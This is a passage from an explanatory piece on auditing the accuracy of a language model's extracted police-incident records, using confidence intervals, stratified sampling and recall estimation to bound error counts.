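$$\frac{\hat{e} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

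Here $\hat{e}$ is the error rate in the sample, $n$ is the sample size and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With $\hat{e} = 0.03$ and $n = 300$, the error rate lies between about 1.6 and 5.6 per cent, so precision lies between 94.4 and 98.4 per cent. In a database of 15,000 entries, roughly 240 to 840 would be wrong. An audit four times as large, with 36 errors in 1,200 entries, would narrow the range to about 330 to 620.

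The auditors should work from the files without seeing the model's answers, and record the type of each error they find. A date that is off by one day and a shooting attributed to the wrong officer each count as one error, but only the second is likely to lead to a lawsuit.

Overall accuracy can be high even when one group of entries is often wrong. Suppose that 600 of the 15,000 entries come from small departments with handwritten forms, and half of these are wrong. Of the other 14,400, only 150 are wrong. The total is 450 errors, or 3 per cent, and a typical sample of 300 would again contain about nine. About six of those errors would be in the 12 or so handwritten files in the sample, a pattern that an attentive auditor might notice. But a department with only 50 entries has about a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample at all.

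The California team's practice of sampling from every year and every type of agency helps with this. An organisation can also deliberately check more entries from a group it is worried about, provided that it weights the results by the size of each group:

$$\hat{e} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\hat{e}_g$$

where $N_g$ is the number of entries in group $g$, $N$ is the total and $\hat{e}_g$ is the error rate found in that group. If auditors check 100 handwritten files and find 50 errors, then check 200 others and find 2, the raw error rate is 17 per cent. The weighted rate is 3 per cent, and the auditors also know that they need to redo the handwritten files. But they can only do this for groups that they thought to separate in advance. If the errors affect people whose names the model misreads, and nobody recorded which names those were, sampling by agency may not reveal the pattern.

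Measuring recall requires a separate audit. Suppose the models classify 1,000 of the 15,000 incidents as misconduct, and staff confirm all 1,000 by hand. To estimate how many cases the models missed, auditors read 300 of the other 14,000 incidents and find three cases of misconduct. By the same formula, the models missed between about 50 and 400 cases, so recall could be between 71 and 95 per cent. A monitor that wanted to publish the number of misconduct cases would need a much larger sample.

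Audit results also apply only to the system that produced the entries. If the company replaces its model or the organisation rewrites the instructions, the old error rate may no longer hold for new entries. The organisation should record which model and instructions produced each entry, and audit a new sample after any change.
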